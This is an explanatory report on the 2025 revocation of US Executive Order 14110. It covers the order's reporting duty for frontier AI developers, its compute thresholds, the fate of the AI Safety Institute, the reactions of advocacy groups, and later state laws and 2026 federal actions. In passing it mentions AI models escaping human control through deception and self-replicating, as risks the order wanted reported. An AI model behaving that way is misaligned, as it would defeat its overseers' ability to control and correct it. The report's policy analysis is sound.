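# AI safety and governance organizations' objections to revoking Executive Order 14110

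## What Executive Order 14110 required and what its revocation ended

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's central policy on artificial intelligence. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it the same way. AI safety and governance organizations warned that revoking the order would deprive the government of information about the most powerful AI models. They were concerned about the reports that developers had to submit to the Commerce Department, the results of safety tests, and the future of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the federal body that tested such models. The strength of these warnings depends on what the order had put in place and which parts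 ended when it was revoked.

Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions that Executive Order 14110 assigned to over 50 federal entities, in areas including biosecurity, visas, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Most were agency tasks such as writing guidelines, commissioning studies or running pilots, but Section 4.2 let the Commerce Department demand information from private companies.

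### The reporting duty

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The order's term covers roughly what most people in the field call frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

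To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

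A covered company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, so a report could be due before a model existed. The company had to describe the physical and digital security around that training, who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who obtains them can run or alter), and how it protected those weights. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things or reveal dangerous abilities, and describe what it had done in response.

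The order separately required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order left the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough, and set these thresholds for the meantime:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
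| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations over the whole of training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations over the whole of training |
| A computing cluster | Machines in one data center, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The two model thresholds are total numbers of operations, while the cluster threshold is a speed, in operations per second. Press coverage sometimes confused the two. CIO Dive, for example, gave the 10²⁶ figure as operations per second. A cluster at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. At a third of it, the same job would take about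 five weeks.

For language models, the usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

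6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little under two-fifths of the threshold. The developer would not have had to report this model, although it might still have had to report the cluster. A model of the same size would have reached the threshold after training on about 41 trillion tokens. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and by the same formula a model with 20 billion parameters would reach it after about 830 billion tokens.

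The Biden administration knew that it had set the general threshold high. When the order came out, CIO Dive quoted a senior official who understood that the threshold would cover no system then on the market and called the measure "primarily forward-looking." In April 2024 Harris and Jaikaran still described the threshold as above most models in use, and cited an estimate that put OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a May 2025 analysis in which one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed the 10²⁶ threshold, but by then the order had been revoked. On these estimates, few if any models on the market crossed the threshold while the reporting duty was in force, so the duty was useful mostly for the reports it required on computing clusters and on training planned or under way.

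### Whether companies had to run tests

Section 4.2 required companies to report red-teaming results. It did not order them to carry out red-teaming.

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies to report red-team test results, but no sentence in it ordered them to run the tests. Section 4.1 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to run red-team tests. Section 4.2 then required companies to report how their models performed in testing based on that guidance. Until the guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it "has conducted" on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such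 tests would have had no results to send. The clause for the period after NIST's guidance is less clear, because it seems to be written on the assumption that tests would take place, and the Commerce Department might have tried to use it to require testing.

Summaries from the time blurred the difference between requiring companies to red-team their models and requiring them to report the results. The law firm Covington (2023) wrote that the order "requires red-teaming" as well as reporting, which goes further than the text. Michigan Public (2023) more accurately reported that companies were already red-teaming their own products and that the order made them share the results. It added that they had to do so before release, but section 4.2 required information "on an ongoing basis" and did not mention release dates. The section also gave the government no power to delay or block a release.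 The revocation therefore ended the requirement to share test results with the federal government, while companies remained as free as before to decide whether to test.

### The revocation and the White House's reasons

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 takes up one line of the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on West Bank sanctions. The opening statement of purpose in Order 14148 covers diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but not AI.

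The administration gave reasons specific to AI on 23 January, with Executive Order 14179. In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House argued that Biden's order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, which would "stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership." It also wanted AI free of "ideological bias." The fact sheet did not identify the reporting duty, or any other specific requirement, as burdensome.

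It also credited the revocation to the order of 23 January. Trump did the same in December 2025 in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry." The earlier date is correct, because the 23 January order, Executive Order 14179, already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110" (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

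Revoking Biden's order did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it. In the January 23 order, Trump told three senior advisers to review all of those actions, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance." He also asked for an AI Action Plan within 180 days.

### What ended and what survived

The Biden administration reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the order apart from a few 2025 deadlines, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In its explainer *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected completed projects to outlast the order, such as NIST's guide to managing the risks of generative AI and new Energy Department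 tools for processing permits.

The order's reporting requirements are no longer in force, according to the Congressional Research Service. Fox News reported that the White House announced in early 2024 that it was using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the reports. Some Republicans in Congress disputed that use of the law.

Other work already under way did not stop immediately. In 2024, the National Science Foundation had launched a pilot that gave researchers computing power and data (House Science Committee, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the pilot's existing projects would probably continue until its planned end in January 2026, though perhaps without new ones. Two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI also stayed in place at first. Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise them, and in April 2025 it issued a new memorandum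 that pressed agencies to adopt AI faster while still requiring them to manage its risks. Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which also came out of the order, was included in a review of all national security memoranda from his term.

The revocation ended a few tasks before they were due. According to Harris and Jaikaran's calendar, agencies had until 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation, to check their data holdings for material that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Guidance on labeling the government's own digital content was due that June.

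Two regulations had not got past the proposal stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have written the reporting duty into Commerce Department regulations. The other would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. Trump's freeze on new rules, also ordered on 20 January, stopped both pending review. The revocation removed the instruction to write the cloud rule but left in place its separate legal basis, a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015. Trump told the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect. His letter, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), shares its title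 with the revoking order.

Some federal AI work had never depended on the order. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress told NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* still lists that mandate but marks Biden's order as rescinded. The safety commitments that sixteen leading AI companies had made to the Biden administration were voluntary from the start, so the revocation did not change what the companies were required to do.

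### The legal origin of the AI Safety Institute

Much of what the government published gave the impression that the order created AISI. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute the same week the order was issued, "at the direction of President Biden," to support the department's new responsibilities under the order. A year later, the department listed the institute first among its achievements in carrying out the order. The subheading of Frazier's (2025) report for the legal site Lawfare, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, likewise described the revocation as reversing the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models."

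Section 4 of the order required NIST to write guidelines and provide testing environments, but the order did not require anyone to found an institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that AISI was not a direct output of the order and that the Commerce Department had created it inside NIST under "longstanding Commerce authorities."

Neither the group nor the department's announcement named those authorities, but there are obvious candidates. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, lists the statutes that give NIST its basic powers, and Congress directed the agency in laws of 2020 and 2022 to support standards for trustworthy AI and set up testbeds. These laws did not require an AI safety institute, but they gave the department plenty of room to organize one. The revocation therefore left AISI in place, as Fortune (2025) also reported a month later. The institute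 did lose the presidential tasks it had been helping to carry out, which had been its clearest political justification.

The AI Safety Institute did not depend on the order, but it was still vulnerable. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* had warned that because an "agency-level administrative change" created the institute, its scope could shift, or it could disappear, without an act of Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute without such an act and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

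## Which organizations objected, and to what

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute still had its name and staff, and Trump had not said what would replace the order's reporting requirement, so organizations that commented on the revocation over the next few weeks were judging partly what had ended and partly what they expected to happen. The harshest statements came from a left-leaning think tank and from privacy, consumer and tech-accountability groups. Organizations that work mainly on advanced AI were milder, and several mentioned the revocation without saying whether it was a mistake.

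### Groups that condemned the revocation

Alondra Nelson, a fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the revocation a "politically-motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement" in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* on 20 January 2025. She had been acting director of the White House science office under Biden and had helped to shape the policy that Trump was undoing. She objected to the loss of transparency from developers about their safety testing and of federal standards for cybersecurity and other AI risks. She argued that the public would be unprotected and therefore "unable to take up the benefits" of AI.

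Nelson explained that last step two days later to the Associated Press, whose report ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. She said people have to trust AI before they will adopt the tools that businesses are building, and surveys showed Americans were among the most mistrustful people in the developed world. But any survey she could cite that week predated the revocation, so the mistrust had either built up before Biden's order or persisted under it. High mistrust may be a good reason to want rules, but it does not show that this order had made anyone more willing to use AI. New America, another think tank, later made a similar case in its comments on the AI Action Plan, arguing that AI could not promote "human flourishing," a stated aim of Trump's own Executive Order 14179, unless people trusted it enough to adopt it.

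She was right that there was no replacement. Trump offered none on 20 January, and his order three days later set no safety requirements for developers to follow until the AI Action Plan was ready. Some businesses disliked the gap too. In Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (7 February), the technology lawyer Aaron Tantleff said clients were telling him "I can't wait" and asked what the guardrails now were. When Trump issued a new AI order in June 2026, Democratic Senator Mark Warner told Fortune (2026) that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year."

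The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, went after the administration's main justification. On 31 January EPIC (2025) called the removal of the order's safeguards "irresponsible" and saw "no evidence" that basic transparency and reporting had "stifled the rampant spread of AI." (Like the White House, it credited the revocation to the order of 23 January.)

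EPIC was probably right about the reporting duty, but its evidence is weaker than it seems. The duty covered few if any models on the market, so it had little chance to slow anyone down. The evidence would look the same even if the duty had been about to become a heavy burden. The spread of AI is also a poor measure of innovation, since existing products can reach more users while new research gets harder. But the order's critics had not shown that it did any damage. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale and an optimist about Trump's approach, called the order too long but would not tell the Associated Press which part was harmful.

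EPIC also claimed that AI already in use was harming individuals and communities, and that removing the order's requirements would make this worse. The second claim is harder to defend for the reporting requirement, because telling the Commerce Department about a training run would not have stopped a landlord's screening software from rejecting the wrong tenants. Biden had dealt with such problems mainly by telling agencies to write guidance.

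Nicole Gill made the broadest claim about lost protections. She runs Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. In its *Statement on President Trump's Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025), she said Biden's order protected Americans from AI fraud, from discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and from unsafe AI tools in healthcare. "With this order gone, these protections disappear," she said. Roll Call had quoted the statement by 7 February.

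This overstates what happened in January. The revocation did not withdraw guidance that agencies had already issued, and Gerry Stegmaier, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told Roll Call that companies would still face legal consequences for decisions they made with AI tools. Gill had a stronger case about the government's own use of AI. A White House budget office memorandum restricted agencies' use of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation thought it especially vulnerable because the new administration wanted to drop that framing. But the memorandum's April 2025 replacement still kept some risk management.

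Gill found the loss of reporting on large models "just as disturbing." She said developers would no longer have to "test or report" the security threats their models posed. She was right that the reporting requirement would end, but the order had never clearly required testing. She asked Congress to pass a law covering both models that threaten security and AI that affects people's rights.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objected to Trump's motives as much as to the effects of the revocation. In Public Citizen's *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, he called the rollback "a giant handout to Trump's new techbro friends." Nelson had also called it payback to Silicon Valley billionaires. Neither gave evidence for the charge, and even if it were true, it would not show whether the order had been useful.

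Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes around the world. He said the industry had been arguing that it could adopt many governance principles voluntarily, and that the country was now running "a live experiment" to test that claim.

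### Groups that thought the effect depended on what came next

In *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) on 20 January, MacKenzie identified one immediate loss: frontier developers no longer had to share safety test results with the federal government. ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, saw "a strong foundation for Trump to advance American AI policy," dating back to Trump's first term, and did not call the repeal a mistake. He said the effect on agencies' work would depend on what Trump told them to do next.

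Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which Gastfriend called a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. In a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*, Gastfriend added that agencies had already frozen the AI policy work they had begun under Biden.

In an explainer in the last week of January, ARI's overall judgement was that the repeal's "immediate impact is limited." Finished projects would probably survive, but ARI thought the guidelines, programs and regulations that came out of the order were more vulnerable. It advised readers to watch the AI Action Plan, the Senate hearings for Trump's nominees to lead the Commerce Department and the White House science office, and the fate of Biden's unfinished rules. Its clearest warning was against simply eliminating AISI, which Trump had not done. ARI wrote that doing so "would create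 a vacuum" that would harm both American industry and the public.

ARI described the reporting duty inconsistently, which makes "limited" harder to interpret. On 20 January it wrote that a requirement had ended, but the explainer called the requirements in the unfinished Commerce Department rule "theoretical." The 20 January account is better because the Biden administration had said that it was already compelling reports.

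Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), played down the effect even more. *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the organization's work as advancing "civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age." Givens told the Associated Press, "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Agencies had written their reports, and companies, other agencies and state governments were already using them. Her colleague Quinn Anex-Ries said in Government Technology's *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader* that state and local governments could keep using the guidance federal agencies had issued under the order.

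MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, presented Givens as a critic of the repeal, but the statement it printed was milder. She praised agencies for developing guidance that supported the use of AI "while respecting people's rights and safety," and noted that this was largely in line with Trump's first-term priorities. She added that "with or without the Order in effect" it was in everyone's interest to keep adopting AI responsibly. Her words may suggest regret, but she did not say that Trump was wrong to revoke the order.

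Givens was right about the reports, since revoking the order does not undo a study that an agency has already published. Her remark does not hold for the reporting duty, which had no end date.

### Comment without a verdict

In its newsletter of 20 February, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the immediate effects of the revocation as "not particularly far-reaching," because agencies had completed the vast majority of their tasks. It said the revocation had ended "one key ongoing feature," the requirement that developers of particularly powerful models share details of their training and disclose all red-teaming results. Other changes, such as agencies' appointment of dozens of chief AI officers, would take more deliberate action to undo. CSET did not say whether losing the reports was a bad thing. It covered the planned job cuts at NIST as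 a separate story.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, was briefer still. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #46*, dated 23 January, called the revocation the new administration's "most significant official action on AI policy so far" and then moved on to Stargate, a private data center venture that Trump had just announced. The newsletter gave much more space to Biden's last-minute export rules for AI chips.

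A day later, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group focused on catastrophic risks from AI, listed the revocation in a two-week timeline in *Biden's Final AI Flurry Raises Important Questions for President Trump to Answer* (2025). The group passed no judgement on the revocation and said that it looked forward to working with the administration. Some of its questions for Trump were about matters that Biden's order had also dealt with, including how cloud companies should respond to foreign customers who want to train large models and what NIST should do next to make AI more reliable. The group also asked who would make sure that large AI developers promptly reported cyber incidents.

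By March the group was asking for more than Biden had required. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), sent to the White House science office, made third-party national security audits of advanced AI its top request. The following week, its *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* (2025) urged the White House budget office to keep and improve the testing of models that agencies buy. The group wanted those tests to cover false outputs, obedience to human commands, security against outside attack, dangerous capabilities and the privacy of classified data. Asking Trump for these measures did not amount to opposing the revocation.

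Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, took a similar approach in TIME that February. In *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, they wrote that the repeal signaled "a new policy approach at a pivotal moment for AI progress," and advised Trump on how to protect America's lead.

A brief search found no January or February 2025 statement on the revocation by the Future of Life Institute or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan research nonprofit, though either may have made one. IAPS sent the government proposals for the AI Action Plan on 14 March in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), but these were not a reaction to the revocation.

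### What safety groups and civil-rights groups feared losing

Nelson, EPIC, Gill and ARI all mentioned the loss of safety-test transparency or reporting, but otherwise they mostly worried about different AI systems. Gill and EPIC were concerned about software already in use, which might deny someone a home or give a doctor bad advice. ARI cared most about whether the government could test and understand frontier models. Nelson shared both concerns. She told the Associated Press that Trump was less supportive than Biden on privacy, civil liberties, civil rights and the safety of advanced systems.

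The difference is clearest on discrimination. Gill saw families losing a protection, while Doug Calidas, ARI's vice president of government affairs, saw a problem that companies already had good reason to fix. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), he said that AI discrimination rarely comes from bad intent and mostly from the historical data that capable systems need. Releasing a biased tool embarrasses a serious company, so developers try to remove the bias, and federal standards could help them do it "more effectively for less money." That incentive works best when outsiders can see the bias. A rejected tenant often can't tell that software was the reason, so the company has little embarrassment to fear.

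An organization's field did not determine the tone of its objection, though. CDT is a civil-rights organization, and Givens was among the calmest people to comment. She and Gastfriend gave much the same reason: Biden had built on policies from Trump's first term, so Trump had something to continue. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also stressed that continuity to the IAPP. Nelson and EPIC put more weight on the lack of any replacement. None of the milder groups said it was holding back to stay on good terms with the new administration.

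Some critics of Biden's order still wanted the government to monitor the leading AI companies. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Washington Examiner that the order had created "vague and burdensome" rules and that regulating AI as a category was premature. But he considered "some basic monitoring and oversight capacity for the top AI labs" essential for national security.

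## The loss of company reports and red-team results

A company that trains a frontier model usually learns what the model can do before anyone else. The reporting duty required the company to share this with the Commerce Department. Without that duty, the federal government learns of a dangerous ability only if the company chooses to disclose it, and a company has more reason to keep quiet when the test results are worse. Vinh Nguyen, an AI specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, later described the same problem in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*: "The government cannot assess what it cannot see." This is the best argument against the revocation, though how much the government lost in practice depends on what companies had been telling it.

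### What the Commerce Department collected

On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defense suppliers, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS gave the date in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and computing clusters large enough to train them.

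Neither document names the companies or describes what the tests found. The Defense Production Act prohibits publishing answers to such surveys unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. The Associated Press noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that little is publicly known about how the exchanges worked. So outsiders can't tell whether officials ever learned from the survey of a danger they would otherwise have missed.

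The department received red-team results even though few if any models in use were above the threshold. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Some companies may have reported on smaller or unreleased models. If so, the government was learning more than the threshold alone would suggest.

xAI's Grok-3, the first model known to have crossed the threshold, was released in February 2025, just after the revocation. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that models are released some time after they are trained, so xAI probably did much of the training while the reporting duty was still in force. If so, it should have reported its plans, but whether it did is not public.

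Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the reporting threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its slow scenario gave roughly 10 models and its fast scenario roughly 80. Trump therefore ended the reporting duty just as it was about to cover models people were using. The loss was small in January 2025 and has probably grown every month since. But a fixed threshold would also have become harder to run, as Epoch AI warned. Officials would have had to read reports on far more models or keep raising the threshold, as Biden's order allowed.

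### What the proposed rule would have added

The September 2024 rule would have turned a single survey into a quarterly requirement. Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have had to cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects listed in Biden's order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

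BIS also proposed small changes to what the duty covered. The networking speed that helped define a large cluster would rise from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and a separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological data. The rule would apply to individuals as well as companies, and to the foreign branches of American firms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on its proposed rule for regular reports until 11 October 2024 but never made the rule final. The public record therefore shows one round of reporting, which BIS officials called a pilot. Trump stopped a monitoring system that was still being built, though critics of the revocation sometimes spoke as if it were mature.

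Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to collect reports but left the government's authority to request them. The Bureau of Industry and Security was using authority under the Defense Production Act that an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated to the Commerce Department, and the revocation did not change that delegation. The new administration could have sent out another survey in January 2025.

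### The case against the duty

Opponents of the order objected first to its legal basis. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the revocation and argued that the Defense Production Act was "meant to encourage production," but that Biden had used it to justify regulating algorithms unilaterally. In March 2024, its analyst had told a House hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" that the order stretched executive authority "well beyond statutory limits." Lawmakers at the hearing were particularly concerned about the use of the Act, and Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that some Republicans in Congress called it a flawed application of the law.

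The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative group that campaigns against the use of emergency powers, asked BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that AI was not an emergency and that the government lacked clear authority over it. The foundation had already sued, on the day BIS sent out its survey, for records on why Biden invoked the law (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024).

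The wording of the law gives BIS a better defense than these critics allowed. BIS relied on a passage that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The passage does not mention an emergency. BIS argued that the makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to depend on AI models, so the government had to know who was building the models, whether they were reliable and how well companies protected them from theft.

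That language suits a one-off industry survey well, but it is a weaker fit for permanent quarterly reports on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although BIS said it needed those results to prepare the defense industry for attacks. The White House did not help its case when its AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, said as the reporting began that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Carrier Management, 2024). That aim is reasonable, but it sounds like consumer protection rather than a study of defense suppliers.

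The second complaint was about the burden. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, said in the summer of 2024 that America was going to "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. BIS, however, estimated the burden at only 5,000 hours of work a year for all companies combined. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), said this was too low, because each report would need work from engineers, testers, sales forecasters and lawyers. It asked for annual reports instead.

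BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours, divided among at most 15 companies, comes to an average of at least 333 hours each. The Chamber mistook that figure for the most that BIS expected any company to spend. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one employee, and BIS described all of the companies involved as "well-resourced." Even if the estimate were several times too low, the cost would be small next to that of training a frontier model.

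Trade secrets were a more serious worry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation said that the rule would put "sensitive proprietary information at risk," and the Chamber wanted the reports exempt from public records requests. The law's ban on publication largely covers deliberate disclosure and does not protect the reports from hackers. A collection of training plans, security measures and cluster locations from every leading American developer would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and was still asking for advice on how to store it.

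### How safety groups answered

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported quarterly reports, suggested an encrypted platform for sending files, and agreed with BIS that the cost of reporting was minimal compared with that of developing large models. It also urged Congress to "explicitly authorize" the requirements, which would have met the objection about executive overreach and protected them from revocation by the next president.

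The group also warned that reporting was "no guarantee that companies will act responsibly." Other safety organizations thought the rule would miss much important information. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) called the rule a "promising first step" in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, but pointed out that a model might show an unexpected ability between quarterly reports. He wanted companies to disclose such abilities within a week.

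Chaudhry also worried about how companies would summarize their tests. Companies normally report average results and may drop outliers. If a model gives useless answers about making a pathogen 99 times and a dangerous one the hundredth time, the average looks reassuring. He therefore asked for the raw data, including outliers, and for anonymous profiles of the testers, since a test run by people who know little biology can be falsely reassuring. He also proposed a registry of large collections of AI chips and a confidential channel for employees whose company's report was misleading.

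IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* likewise proposed a voluntary reporting channel for employees and outsiders. It also recommended that BIS request extra reports after sudden breakthroughs and pass safety-critical information to other bodies that could use it.

These comments make the loss look smaller in one way, because by the safety groups' own account the reporting duty would have given the government a slow and partial picture, written by the companies. But all three groups were proposing additions to a duty they expected to continue, and after January 2025 there was no federal duty to add to.

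### State laws

States created the next binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute threshold as Biden's order. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers, which comes close to what Chaudhry had asked for.

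New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that the act applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

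In some ways these state laws are stronger than what Trump revoked. Legislatures passed them, so a new governor can't cancel them by executive order, and they make some information public. But incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and they go to state officials, who lack federal agencies' classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers.

### The order of June 2026

The federal government returned to the problem after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved able to find and exploit hidden software flaws on its own. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for a cybersecurity review, up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Ferren and Nguyen explain that the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models count. An earlier draft had set a 90-day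 window, but Trump pulled it over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who had objected.

PPC Land called the logic of the new order "structurally identical" to that of Biden's. The aims are similar, but Biden's order required companies to describe their models and tests, while Trump's asks them to give the government access to the model. Access provides better evidence than a report because government testers can look for outliers that a company might leave out. But companies can decline the new review, and it is about cybersecurity, whereas Biden's reporting requirement also covered biological weapons and self-replication.

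Matthew Ferren expected the leading American developers to take part anyway, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later." He may well be right, which would weaken the objection somewhat, since companies would be reporting dangerous abilities to the government without a legal duty. But that motive lasts only as long as companies believe regulation is likely, and it is weakest for a company that has something to hide.

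In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Future of Life Institute president Anthony Aguirre called the order "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough." He wanted a mandatory review before release, with power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Restoring Biden's reporting requirement would not have satisfied him, because it never gave the government that power. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes a similar complaint about enforcement from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, who said no federal agency had "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong."

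Other groups objected to the secrecy. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration met the leading developers in August to settle how the reviews would work, but kept the resulting framework private. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Eight days later, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition thanked Trump for his efforts on AI but told him the framework "must be public." Under Biden the companies' answers were secret, but anyone could read the proposed rule and object to it, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation did.

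### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its main recommendations: internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several of the companies' existing practices already matched these recommendations. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

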